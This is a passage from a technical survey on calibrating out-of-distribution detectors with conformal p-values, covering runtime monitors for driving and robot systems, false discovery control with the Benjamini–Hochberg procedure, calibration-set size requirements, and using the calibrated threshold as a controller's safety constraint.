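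The size of the calibration set limits how fast the total can grow, because no p-value can be below 1/(n+1). With 2,040 calibration images, ln M is at most 43.6, so an alarm takes at least 5 frames at these settings. With 127 images the maximum is 20.9, and an alarm takes at least 11 frames. Another setting in the paper has K = 10. With fewer than 28 calibration images, ln M could never exceed that allowance, and the monitor would stay silent whatever the camera saw. (These figures use the p-value with the +1. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out, so an image stranger than every calibration image gets a p-value of zero and M becomes infinite, unless the software sets a floor.)

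The ten p-values are not independent, although the paper treats them as if they were. The codes are drawn independently but from the same frame, so a frame that is hard to reconstruct gives ten high scores. In the extreme case where all ten p-values are equal, M reaches 20 whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.11. This would happen for about 11% of normal frames, while Ville's inequality allows at most 5%. With 20 reconstructions, the figure rises to 17%. In one normal test drive, the total rose as the car passed a speed limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

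The paper's other monitor uses a one-class network, which learns to map normal images close to a central point and scores each image by its squared distance from that point. The network gives only one score per frame, so the monitor computes M from the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames and raises an alarm when ln M exceeds a fixed level.

### Tests in a driving simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake from an initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h. The training and calibration images showed only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain changed the images but not the grip of the tyres. In one drive with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

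The training set had 8,160 images and the calibration set had 2,040. Of the 200 test drives, 108 stayed within the normal range of rain and 92 went beyond it. Both monitors detected all 92. The ranges in the table cover the different alarm settings tested.

| Score | p-values combined | False alarms in 108 normal drives | Average delay (frames) | Typical time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0–2 | 17.9–19.8 | 19 ms |
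| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 18.7–19.3 | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0–2 | 17.6–18.5 | 75 ms |
| One-class | 5 | 1–2 | 15.1–20.9 | 2 ms |
| One-class | 10 | 0–1 | 14.4–17.8 | 2 ms |
| One-class | 20 | 0–1 | 12.0–13.3 | 2 ms |

The camera took a frame every 50 milliseconds, too fast for the autoencoder with 20 reconstructions to process. The delays were 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, enough for a car at 95 km/h to travel 16 to 28 metres. Some delay was unavoidable because the rain increased gradually, and a frame with a rain level just above 20 looks almost the same as one just below.

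The false alarm counts are encouraging but come from little driving. The one normal drive the paper describes in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, all 108 total about 13 minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the alarm settings by searching for ones that kept average delays below 25 frames, apparently on the same drives. Calibration therefore provides no guarantee about the rate of these alarms, even though each one depends on conformal p-values.

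In a second experiment, attackers painted black lines on the road to mislead a network that steered directly from camera images. With only 127 calibration images, the monitors detected the attack in all 105 drives, 69 of which ended in a crash. Every drive contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

A later version changed the score but kept the bet and the CUSUM rule. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) trained one network both to reconstruct the image and to predict the distance, so that the reconstruction depends on the prediction. They also weighted each pixel's error by how much that pixel influenced the predicted distance. A badly reconstructed road sign should then add less to the score if it has little influence on the predicted distance.

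### The cost of sharing one calibration set

Reusing one calibration set makes the p-values dependent even if the frames are independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, normal inputs all tend to get p-values that are too small.

Two p-values computed from the same n calibration scores have a correlation of exactly 1/(n+2). The calibration scores divide the number line into n+1 gaps, and the gap where a new score lands determines its p-value. The first new score splits its gap in two. The second is then equally likely to land in any of n+2 gaps, two of which give it the same p-value as the first. This is equivalent to copying the first p-value with probability 1/(n+2) and otherwise drawing a fresh one, which gives the correlation. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation stays the same if we apply any function, such as a logarithm, to both p-values.

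With n = 1,000, the correlation is only about 0.001. But 3,000 new inputs form about 4.5 million pairs, and their small correlations together make the variance of a sum over these inputs about four times what it would be under independence.

Fisher's combination test, a standard way to check whether a whole batch is in-distribution, adds up −2 ln p over the m inputs in the batch. For independent uniform p-values, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2m. A 5% test flags the batch as containing OOD inputs if the sum falls in the top 5% of that distribution. With a shared calibration set, the sum has the right mean but a larger variance than the chi-square distribution.

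Let γ = m/n be the number of new inputs per calibration example. Bates and colleagues show that as n grows, the average false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645/√(1+γ). The rate can be far higher for individual calibration sets. The last column gives the false alarm rate that one in ten calibration sets exceeds.

| New inputs per calibration example | Average false alarm rate | Exceeded by the unluckiest tenth |
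|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 23.0% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 99.2% |

At 30 frames a second, a monitor with 1,000 calibration examples reaches the fourth row after 100 seconds, even if successive frames are independent.

Dividing the sum by √(1+γ) may look like the obvious correction, but it shrinks the mean as well as the spread. The correct version shrinks only the distance from the mean. Writing T for Fisher's sum, it compares

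2m + (T − 2m) / √(1+γ)

with the usual chi-square cut-off. For m = 3,000 and n = 1,000, the uncorrected test raises an alarm when T is at least 6,181, and the corrected test when it is at least 6,363. Dividing the whole sum would raise the cut-off to 12,363, more than twice the mean for normal inputs, so the test would detect almost nothing.

The correction also shows how much a long stream can reveal. The average of −ln p is 1 for normal inputs, and the corrected test raises an alarm when it exceeds 1 by about

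1.645 × √(1/m + 1/n).

Adding new inputs reduces only the first term under the root. With 1,000 calibration examples, the average must exceed 1 by at least 5.2% to raise a flag, however long the monitor runs. The effect of a weaker change in the inputs can't be reliably distinguished from chance variation in the calibration set.

This correction restores the 5% false alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. With three new inputs per calibration example, a tenth of calibration sets still give a rate above 14%. For a guarantee on the set in use, Bates and colleagues suggest their calibration-conditional p-values, which are independent once the calibration set is fixed. However, the Simes version works poorly with Fisher's test because it sets p-values above about one half to 1, which removes 15% of the expected sum for normal inputs. For 3,000 inputs, that is about 920, five times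 the margin between the mean and the uncorrected cut-off.

The running bet has the same weakness. With 1,000 calibration examples, normal inputs have an average −ln p above 1 for about 45% of calibration sets. In those cases, if the monitor never resets its bet, the bettor's money eventually grows without limit even when every input is normal. A sliding window or a CUSUM allowance stops these small gains from building up. Dependence between p-values does less harm to the usual method for selecting individual inputs from a batch, which the next section covers.

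### Neighbouring frames

A larger calibration set reduces the correlation caused by shared calibration scores, but not the correlation caused by neighbouring frames looking alike. If a normal but unusual lorry stays in view for two seconds, 60 frames in a row may get p-values near 0.02. A test that assumes independence counts this single event as 60 separate rare events.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a bet on successive frames would keep growing even on normal driving, so their one-class monitor uses a short window. They argue that if the camera is fast enough, the frames in the window differ mainly by random noise and are roughly exchangeable with each other. But the p-values are reliable only if the frames are also exchangeable with the calibration images. Ten identical frames, for example, are exchangeable with each other but produce ten identical p-values.

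Setting a separate threshold for each step of a task does not solve the problem either. If a robot's task has 100 steps, each with a 5% false alarm rate, then 5% of normal runs will set off at least one alarm if the alarms always coincide, and 99.4% will if they are independent.

### Treating a whole trajectory as one example

The usual fix is to calibrate on complete runs. The developer records many normal runs and reduces each to one number, such as its highest score. The developer then sets the threshold by applying the ordinary conformal rule to these numbers. If a new normal run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the probability of any false alarm during that run is at most α, however the frames within it depend on each other. However, n is now the number of runs. The 2,040 calibration images for the braking system would fill only about 15 drives of 140 frames each, which is too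 few for a 5% limit.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this approach to detect erratic robots. The robot's control model plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. The score measures how much successive plans differ over the time steps they share. A robot whose plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right would score high. The monitor adds up the scores during the run. Since no score is negative, the total is highest at the end, so ranking the final totals of successful runs gives one threshold for the whole run.

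Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs for each simulated task. On a box-closing task under familiar conditions, the monitor raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs, close to the intended 95%. A real robot that pushed a chair under a table had only 10 calibration runs. The monitor detected 8 of 10 failures and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful runs. With 10 calibration runs, the lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that the conformal rule could have guaranteed was 1/11, or 9.1%.

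Scores often rise during difficult steps such as grasping, so a single threshold for the whole run can be too high in quiet phases. Some newer monitors therefore vary the threshold over time but still calibrate it on whole runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that follow spoken-style instructions, and averages the model's internal features over short windows to reduce repetition between steps.

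Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, explain how to build such a threshold in detail. Their robot monitor has two scores, one for the risk of failure in the current image and one for the risk after the robot's next planned actions. They trained both on successful and failed runs but calibrated them on successful runs alone. For each score, the calibration has four steps:

1. Put about 30% of the calibration runs in one group and 70% in another.
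2. From the smaller group, compute the average score at each moment and a measure of how much scores vary at that moment.
3. For each run in the larger group, find the largest rise above the average at any moment, in units of that variation.
4. Rank these values to get a multiplier q. The threshold at each moment is the average plus q times the variation.

Only the larger group determines q, so its size corresponds to n. The table shows how small these groups are, and its last column gives the lowest target rate at which the conformal rank rule would have a finite threshold.

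| Tasks | Successful calibration runs | Runs that set q | Lowest usable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 50 | about 35 | 2.8% |
| RoboTwin-8 (simulated) | 32 | about 22 | 4.3% |
| Folding cloth (real) | 50 | about 35 | 2.8% |
| Stacking plates (real) | 20 | about 14 | 6.7% |
| Picking up cubes (real) | 20 | about 14 | 6.7% |

A failed run in LIBERO-10 lasts 535 frames. Even if successful runs are half as long, the 50 calibration runs contain more than 13,000 frames, but they count as 35 examples. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 5% to 25%, and 14 runs are too few for a 5% limit. They use an ordinary percentile instead of the conformal rank, so their threshold is always finite, and they claim no finite-sample guarantee.

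Their monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. If each score has a false alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can be as high as 2α. At α = 0.15, the monitor raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs (28%) with one robot-control model and in 3 of 90 (3%) with another. Separately, the scores had false alarm rates of 17% to 19% with the first model and 2% with the second. With 35 calibration runs, the Beta law puts the middle 90% of single-score rates between about 6% and 24%. The first model's rates fit this range, but the second model's are lower than chance in the calibration set would usually produce. A developer could avoid the doubling by calibrating a single threshold on the larger of the two standardised rises in each run.

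Liu and colleagues also compared whole-run calibration with separate thresholds for each moment. For the current-image score on LIBERO-10 with the first model, separate thresholds raised an alarm after 15% of a failed run on average, and whole-run calibration after 45%, counting a missed failure as 100%. But balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was 62% with separate thresholds and 74% with whole-run calibration. Separate thresholds therefore gained much of their apparent speed by raising more false alarms.

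Collecting enough runs can take a lot of work. The cube-picking robot succeeds in half its attempts, so the 299 successes needed for 95% confidence in a 1% limit would take about 600 attempts.

Video from a car's camera doesn't divide naturally into runs, so the developer has to cut it into blocks and treat each block as one example. Short blocks may still depend on their neighbours. Longer blocks are closer to independent, but they give fewer examples per hour and do not reduce the amount of recording needed. With one-minute blocks and α = 0.05, 19 minutes of normal driving make an alarm possible, and the limit allows one false alarm every 20 minutes on average. With one-hour blocks, the figures are 19 hours and 20 hours. Whatever the block length, a developer needs almost 1,000 hours of normal recordings to guarantee an average of at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours with a monitor that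 can still raise an alarm.

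## Picking out-of-distribution inputs from a batch

Some detectors judge a batch of inputs at once. A bank, for example, might score a day's payments overnight and give the suspicious ones to a person to check in the morning. When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be false even at a low false alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a 5% false alarm rate gives about 50 false flags and at most 10 true ones.

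A stricter cut-off reduces false flags but needs more calibration data. The most cautious choice, the Bonferroni rule, divides the acceptable risk by the number of inputs. To keep the probability of even one false flag among 1,000 inputs at or below 10%, the detector flags only inputs with p-values of at most 0.0001. It needs at least 9,999 calibration examples to flag anything at that cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a large calibration set, a fixed cut-off could be only slightly looser and still meet this 10% limit.

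Limiting the false discovery rate is less demanding, because it allows a few false flags as long as most flags are genuine. The standard method is a procedure Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In this section, α is the target false discovery rate instead of the target false alarm rate, and m is the number of inputs in the batch. The procedure has three steps:

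1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

Take ten new inputs, 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10.

| Rank k | p-value | Cut-off αk/m | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
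| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 to 10 | 0.35 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.10 | no |

The largest qualifying rank is 4, so the procedure flags the first four inputs, including the third, even though its p-value is above the cut-off in its row. If the fourth p-value were 0.05, the largest qualifying rank would be 2, and the third input would no longer be flagged, even with its own p-value unchanged.

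Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, describe an equivalent version that works directly on the scores and shows why the procedure makes sense. For any threshold, let K be the number of batch scores at or above it and V the number of calibration scores at or above it. Normal inputs should reach the threshold about as often as calibration examples do, so a cautious estimate of the share of false flags is

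(V + 1)/(n + 1) × m/K.

The procedure uses the threshold that flags the most inputs while keeping this estimate at or below α. In the example, three calibration scores are at least as high as the fourth-highest batch score, so the estimate is 4/100 × 10/4, or 10%.

Because the estimate treats all m inputs as normal, the actual false discovery rate is at most α times the share of normal inputs, which is needlessly low if many inputs are OOD. Storey's correction estimates the share of normal inputs from the number of large p-values and relaxes the cut-offs to match. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is still at most α when all the p-values come from one calibration set.

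### Why one shared calibration set is enough

The procedure's original proof assumed independent p-values, but sharing a calibration set makes them dependent. This dependence invalidates Fisher's test, so it is not obvious that this procedure remains valid. Giving each input its own calibration examples would restore independence, but splitting 1,000 examples among 1,000 inputs would leave only one for each. Another fix works under any dependence but divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the batch size. This sum is about 7.5 for a batch of 1,000.

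Neither fix is necessary, because the dependence is harmless. Bates and colleagues prove that when one normal input has a higher p-value, the other p-values also tend to be higher. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure keeps its guarantee under this kind of positive dependence.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. They add the score of one normal input from the batch to the n calibration scores, which gives a pool of n+1 scores. The pooled scores are exchangeable, so the rank of the added score is independent of how the other batch inputs compare with the pool. Removing the added score recovers the ordinary p-values, and lowers the p-value of every other input that scored at or below it by 1/(n+1). The higher the added score, the more inputs this affects, so a low p-value for one normal input goes with lower or equal p-values for the others.

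As a result, false flags come in clusters. The guarantee is still only marginal, so the false discovery rate for one calibration set can be well above α.

Mary and Roquain show that the limit is exact if no scores tie and α(n+1)/m is a whole number. The false discovery rate then equals α times the share of normal inputs. For a batch of 100 and α = 0.10, the whole-number condition holds with 999 calibration examples, 1,999 and so on. Their proof requires the normal inputs in the batch to be exchangeable with the calibration examples and independent of the OOD inputs, so neighbouring video frames would not qualify. *Almost Controlled* (2026) shows that the guarantee does not extend to weighted p-values, where the false discovery rate can slightly exceed its target.

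### How many calibration examples a batch needs

Suppose that a batch contains m₁ OOD inputs and that all of them score above every calibration example. Each then has the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n+1). The procedure is certain to flag them if this is at most the cut-off for rank m₁, which is αm₁/m. Rearranging gives the size rule

n + 1 ≥ m / (αm₁).

The size of the batch matters only through the share of OOD inputs, m₁/m.

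| Share of inputs that are OOD | Smallest n at α = 0.10 | Smallest n at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 199 |
| 5% | 199 | 399 |
| 1% | 999 | 1,999 |
| 0.5% | 1,999 | 3,999 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 19,999 |

If a batch of 1,000 contains a single OOD input, the required number is 9,999, the same as for the Bonferroni rule.

With n = m = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. If ten OOD inputs all outscore the calibration set, it always flags them. If the batch has only five OOD inputs, at least five normal inputs generally have to outscore the whole calibration set too. The five highest scores among the batch's 995 normal inputs and the 1,000 calibration inputs would then all have to come from the batch. The probability is about one half for each score and about 3% for all five. When this happens, the procedure flags the five OOD inputs but also at least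 five normal ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach prove in *Beyond Validity* that no score can do better, and they calculate the highest possible average power as 3.1%.

Adding calibration examples can slightly lower the highest possible power. With five OOD inputs, it falls from 3.1% at n = 1,000 to 2.4% at n = 1,100, because normal inputs are less likely to outscore a larger calibration set. The maximum is 33.3% at n = 1,998 and jumps to 100% at n = 1,999.

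Randomised p-values do not solve the problem. At n = 1,000, a perfectly separated OOD input gets a randomised p-value below 0.0005, the cut-off for rank 5, only half the time. On average, about three inputs in the batch would fall below that cut-off, but the procedure requires five.

The size rule gives the minimum calibration-set size for perfect scores. Mary and Roquain found that the procedure needs n ≈ m/(kα) calibration examples to do about as well as an ideal version that knows the exact distribution of normal scores. This formula has the same form as the size rule, but k is the number of OOD inputs that the ideal version would reliably find. The constants in their proof are loose, but the formula fitted their simulations well. In batches of 1,000 with α = 0.2, it predicted that about 20 calibration examples would be enough when 500 inputs were OOD, and about 625 when only ten were.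 They also prove that if n is far below m, no procedure that uses only these scores can both limit the false discovery rate and match the ideal version for every distribution.

Their application was a search for faint galaxies in images from a telescope in Chile. The candidates were the m = 3.3 million local peaks in brightness. The astronomers had no images known to be free of galaxies, so they inverted the n = 2.3 million local dips and used them as calibration scores. This works only if noise produces dips and peaks of similar size. At a 20% target, the procedure picked out 105 peaks. Mary and Roquain estimate that at least 50 galaxies were fairly easy to detect, so their rule requires about 330,000 calibration scores. The astronomers had seven times as many.

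### Two scores with the same AUROC

Having enough calibration data does not help if too few OOD inputs get extreme scores. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated artificial scores that had the same AUROC but placed different numbers of OOD inputs in the extreme tail. For each setting, they drew 400 calibration sets and tested each on 512 batches of 1,000 inputs, with α = 0.10. The table shows results for calibration sets of 1,000 examples and batches in which 5% of inputs are OOD.

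| AUROC | OOD inputs scoring above 99.5% of normal inputs | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 49.5% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 9.6% |

The first two scores have the same AUROC, but the first detects almost none of the OOD inputs and the second detects half. The last score also does far better than the first, despite its lower AUROC. Calibration is not the cause, because the first two scores would still have a power of only 0.1% and 52.3% if the exact distribution of normal scores were known.

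A short calculation shows what a score has to achieve. At some threshold, let t be the false alarm rate, D the detection rate and π the share of inputs that are OOD. The detector flags a share (1−π)t + πD of the batch, and the procedure estimates the share of false flags as t divided by that number. In a large batch, this estimate is at most α when

D/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π.

With α = 0.10, the detection rate must be at least 181 times the false alarm rate if 5% of inputs are OOD, and at least 901 times if 1% are. In the first row of the table, the ratio never exceeds 9 at any threshold, so only chance can produce a flag. The earlier bell-curve example, with OOD scores shifted up by 2, detects 37% of OOD inputs at a 1% false alarm rate, a ratio of 37. The ratio becomes high enough only at thresholds much further into the tail, which few OOD inputs reach.

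### Calibration sets of the same size

The cut-off depends on very few calibration examples because it lies so far out. Hennhöfer and Preisach measured this effect using normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.99, equivalent to a shift of about 3.3. They again used 1,000 calibration examples, batches of 1,000 and α = 0.10.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Average power | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least half |
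|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 2% | 43.1% | 68.3% | 63.7% |

In the second row, the detector finds either most of the OOD inputs or none, because ten inputs have to qualify together and the batch contains only ten OOD inputs.

In the third row, power averaged 43.1% but varied widely between calibration sets of the same size drawn from the same distribution. It was below 9.6% for one set in ten and above 70.5% for another one in ten. When the procedure flags 10 to 19 inputs, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and when it flags 20 to 29, the threshold is the second highest. One very unusual normal example in the calibration set can therefore keep the procedure from flagging most of the 20 OOD inputs, in this batch and in every later one.

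A larger calibration set helps, but it should be larger than the size rule requires. With 0.5% OOD inputs, 1,999 calibration examples satisfy the rule, yet even with 2,500, average power was only 18.0%, compared with 44.5% if the exact distribution of normal scores were known.

### A shortage of calibration data or a weak score?

A developer whose detector flags very few inputs has to decide whether to collect more normal examples or improve the score. The developer can check the size rule first, because it requires only n, m, α and a guess at the number of OOD inputs. If the batch is likely to contain fewer than m/(α(n+1)) OOD inputs, changing the score won't help much.

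If the size rule is satisfied, the developer can vary the calibration-set size and the score separately to see which one limits power. If power rises when the calibration set grows and the score stays the same, calibration data were scarce. If power rises only with a different score, the old score was too weak. Measuring power requires labelled OOD examples, which the developer can also use to measure tail recall directly. Tail recall is the share of OOD inputs that score above nearly all normal ones, with the threshold set to give a false alarm rate of απ. This is the rate the procedure allows when it flags as many inputs as there are OOD ones.

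Hennhöfer and Preisach ran these comparisons on eight public datasets with three detectors: an isolation forest, a related method based on nearest neighbours (iNNE), and one that uses a histogram of each feature (HBOS). Each batch had 100 inputs, five of them OOD, and α was 0.10, so the size rule requires 199 calibration examples. For each dataset, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC. Tail recall here is the share of OOD inputs that score above 99.5% of normal ones.

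| Dataset | AUROC | Tail recall | Power, n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 98% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 36% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 21% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Annthyroid | 0.939 | 25% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Mammography | 0.884 | 18% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
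| Satellite | 0.867 | 42% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| Magic Gamma | 0.779 | 21% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

With 100 calibration examples, every detector fails, and even a perfect score would have an average power of only 2.6%. With 250, a perfect score would find every OOD input. Power on Shuttle rises to 72.2%, so the shortage of calibration data had been the main problem on that dataset. On the other datasets, power remains low even with 2,000 examples, because too few OOD inputs have scores in the tail.

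Across all 24 combinations of dataset and detector, doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 typically changed power by 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 3.3. Changing the detector typically changed power by 3.8 points, and on PageBlocks it raised power from 3.2% to 25.0%. AUROC was a poor predictor of power, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.92 for tail recall. For example, AUROC is higher on Pendigits than on Satellite, but power is eight times as high on Satellite.

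These results may flatter the detectors, since Hennhöfer and Preisach chose datasets on which the scores worked at least some of the time.

### What else is in the batch

Whether an input is flagged also depends on the other inputs in the batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one OOD input's score and p-value the same while changing the rest of the batch. With 2,500 calibration examples and an AUROC of 0.99, the procedure flagged the input 74.5% of the time when it was the only OOD input in a batch of 25, but 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine normal inputs in the larger batch with OOD ones raised the figure to 69.9%. On the real datasets, with 2,000 calibration examples, enlarging the batch from 10 to 100 inputs cut the typical chance of flagging a lone OOD input from 33% to 9% with iNNE, and from 22% to 4% with HBOS.

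Splitting the data into small batches to find more OOD inputs can produce many false flags, because the false discovery rate is an average over batches and a batch without flags counts as zero. With one input per batch, the procedure flags every input whose p-value is at most α. At α = 0.10, 1,000 such batches with 10 OOD inputs between them would produce about 99 false flags, although the false discovery rate in each batch is within its limit. The batch should contain the inputs that a person will review together, and the developer has to define it before looking at the p-values.

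If OOD inputs tend to occur together, the detector can use this. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe a method that takes account of information such as time, place or group:

1. Pair each new input with a spare normal example and compute a p-value for both.
2. Divide both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more common.
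3. For any cut-off, count the new inputs whose weighted p-values are at or below it and lower than their partners'. Count the spare examples in the same way.
4. Estimate the share of false flags as 1 plus the number of such spare examples, divided by the number of such new inputs. Use the largest cut-off at which this is at most α.

A normal input and its partner are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the lower value. The spare examples therefore show how many false flags to expect, provided that swapping the two members of a pair does not change the weights. The method needs m spare normal examples on top of the calibration set, so a batch of 1,000 needs 1,000 spares. It also cannot flag fewer than 1/α inputs (ten at α = 0.10), however many normal examples there are.

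Sometimes it is enough to know which groups of inputs contain OOD ones. Bates and colleagues used Fisher's test to combine the p-values in each group of ten inputs, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the groups. Half of the inputs in the affected groups were OOD. On a mammography dataset, this method found 59.9% of the affected groups at a 10% target. Testing inputs individually had found only 17.6% of the OOD inputs, even at a looser target of 20%.

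### The price of a guarantee for one calibration set

An operator with a single calibration set may want a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average across calibration sets. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated batches of 1,000 inputs at α = 0.10, where 50 inputs were OOD and had bell-curve scores shifted up by 3. With 1,000 calibration examples, the false discovery rate exceeded 10% for 31% of the calibration sets. The Simes-adjusted p-values described earlier reduced that share to at most 2%, but also reduced the average power.

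| p-values | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7% | 60.8% |
| Adjusted, δ = 0.20 | 5.0% | 51.5% |
| Adjusted, δ = 0.10 | 0.1% | 48.1% |
| Adjusted, δ = 0.05 | 0.0% | 42.4% |

The size rule explains most of this loss. The adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value, so more inputs have to qualify together. With 1,000 calibration examples, 33 inputs have to qualify for δ = 0.20, 46 for δ = 0.10 and 60 for δ = 0.05, and the batch contains only 50 OOD inputs. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.10, ten are enough. The adjustment multiplies the required number of calibration examples by about 2 ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 for δ = 0.10.

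On the eight real datasets, the adjustment greatly reduced power even with 2,000 calibration examples. The ordinary procedure typically exceeded its target for 37% of calibration sets. With δ = 0.10, the adjustment kept that share at 5% or less for every combination of dataset and detector, but median power fell from 10.3% to 0.7%. Only the three detectors on Shuttle kept at least half of their power.

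Bates and colleagues found a smaller loss on some datasets. They used an isolation forest with at most 2,000 calibration examples, and applied Storey's correction with a target false discovery rate of 20%. Of the inputs, 10% were OOD. They adjusted the p-values using the Monte Carlo method with δ = 0.10. The second and third columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across calibration sets.

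| Dataset | False discovery rate, ordinary | Adjusted | Average power, ordinary | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The different settings probably explain much of the contrast. The adjusted size rule requires about 230 calibration examples with a 20% target and 10% OOD inputs, but about 920 with a 10% target and 5% OOD inputs, so 2,000 examples leave a much smaller margin for imperfect scores in the second setting.

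The table also shows how far the ordinary procedure exceeds the target false discovery rate, which a count of the calibration sets above the target does not. On credit card payments, the worst tenth of calibration sets gave a rate above 22.8%, compared with the target of 20%. A fraud team would hardly notice the difference, and would lose about a tenth of its detections by using the adjustment to prevent it. On the digits, the adjustment loses more than three quarters of the detections. An operator who needs the stronger guarantee there should collect more calibration examples before using the adjustment.

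## Using the threshold as a constraint on a controller

The controller in a robot or a car can use the threshold directly as a limit on its actions. It can do this in two ways, and a shortage of calibration examples affects them in opposite directions.

An OOD limit keeps the controller in familiar conditions. The controller scores each possible action by how unfamiliar its result would be, and rejects the action if the score exceeds the threshold. A safety margin instead uses a prediction error as the score, such as the distance between a robot's planned position and its actual one. Most new errors stay at or below the threshold, so the controller keeps the planned position at least that far from every obstacle.

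If n is below 1/α − 1, both thresholds are infinite. An infinite OOD limit excludes no plans, so the controller behaves as if it had no detector, whereas an infinite safety margin excludes every plan.

A finite threshold can also be too high, in which case the OOD limit allows risky actions and the safety margin blocks safe plans.

### Forbidding unfamiliar actions

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a controller with an OOD limit. UNISafe relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. The controller can use these predictions to try out actions before the robot moves, but they can be badly wrong in situations that the training data did not cover. In one simulation, the training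 data never showed a car entering a forbidden zone. When the world model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

UNISafe works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and an action. Each network outputs a bell curve, with a best guess and a spread.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree. The score u is the entropy, a measure of spread, of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all the networks output the same wide curve, the outcome is noisy but familiar, and u is zero. If they output narrow curves in different places, u is large.
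3. Compute u at every step of each held-out trajectory, and use a high percentile, such as the 95th, as the trajectory's score.
4. Rank these scores and set the threshold ε by the conformal rule.
5. Treat every step with u above ε as a failure. These steps form the OOD failure set. Add the failures that the world model has learned to recognise, such as a falling block.
6. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to find the states from which failure is unavoidable, and to learn a fallback policy that steers away from them.
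7. When the robot is running, check each proposed action. If its u is above ε, or if it leads too close to failure, replace it with the fallback action. If the fallback action also has u above ε, stop the robot and ask a person for help.

In symbols, each state has a safety value

V = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u), the highest V that one action can reach).

Here ℓ is negative in a known failure, and κ is a positive constant. V is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure. If ε is infinite, the middle term drops out, leaving an ordinary safety filter that accounts only for the failures in its training data.

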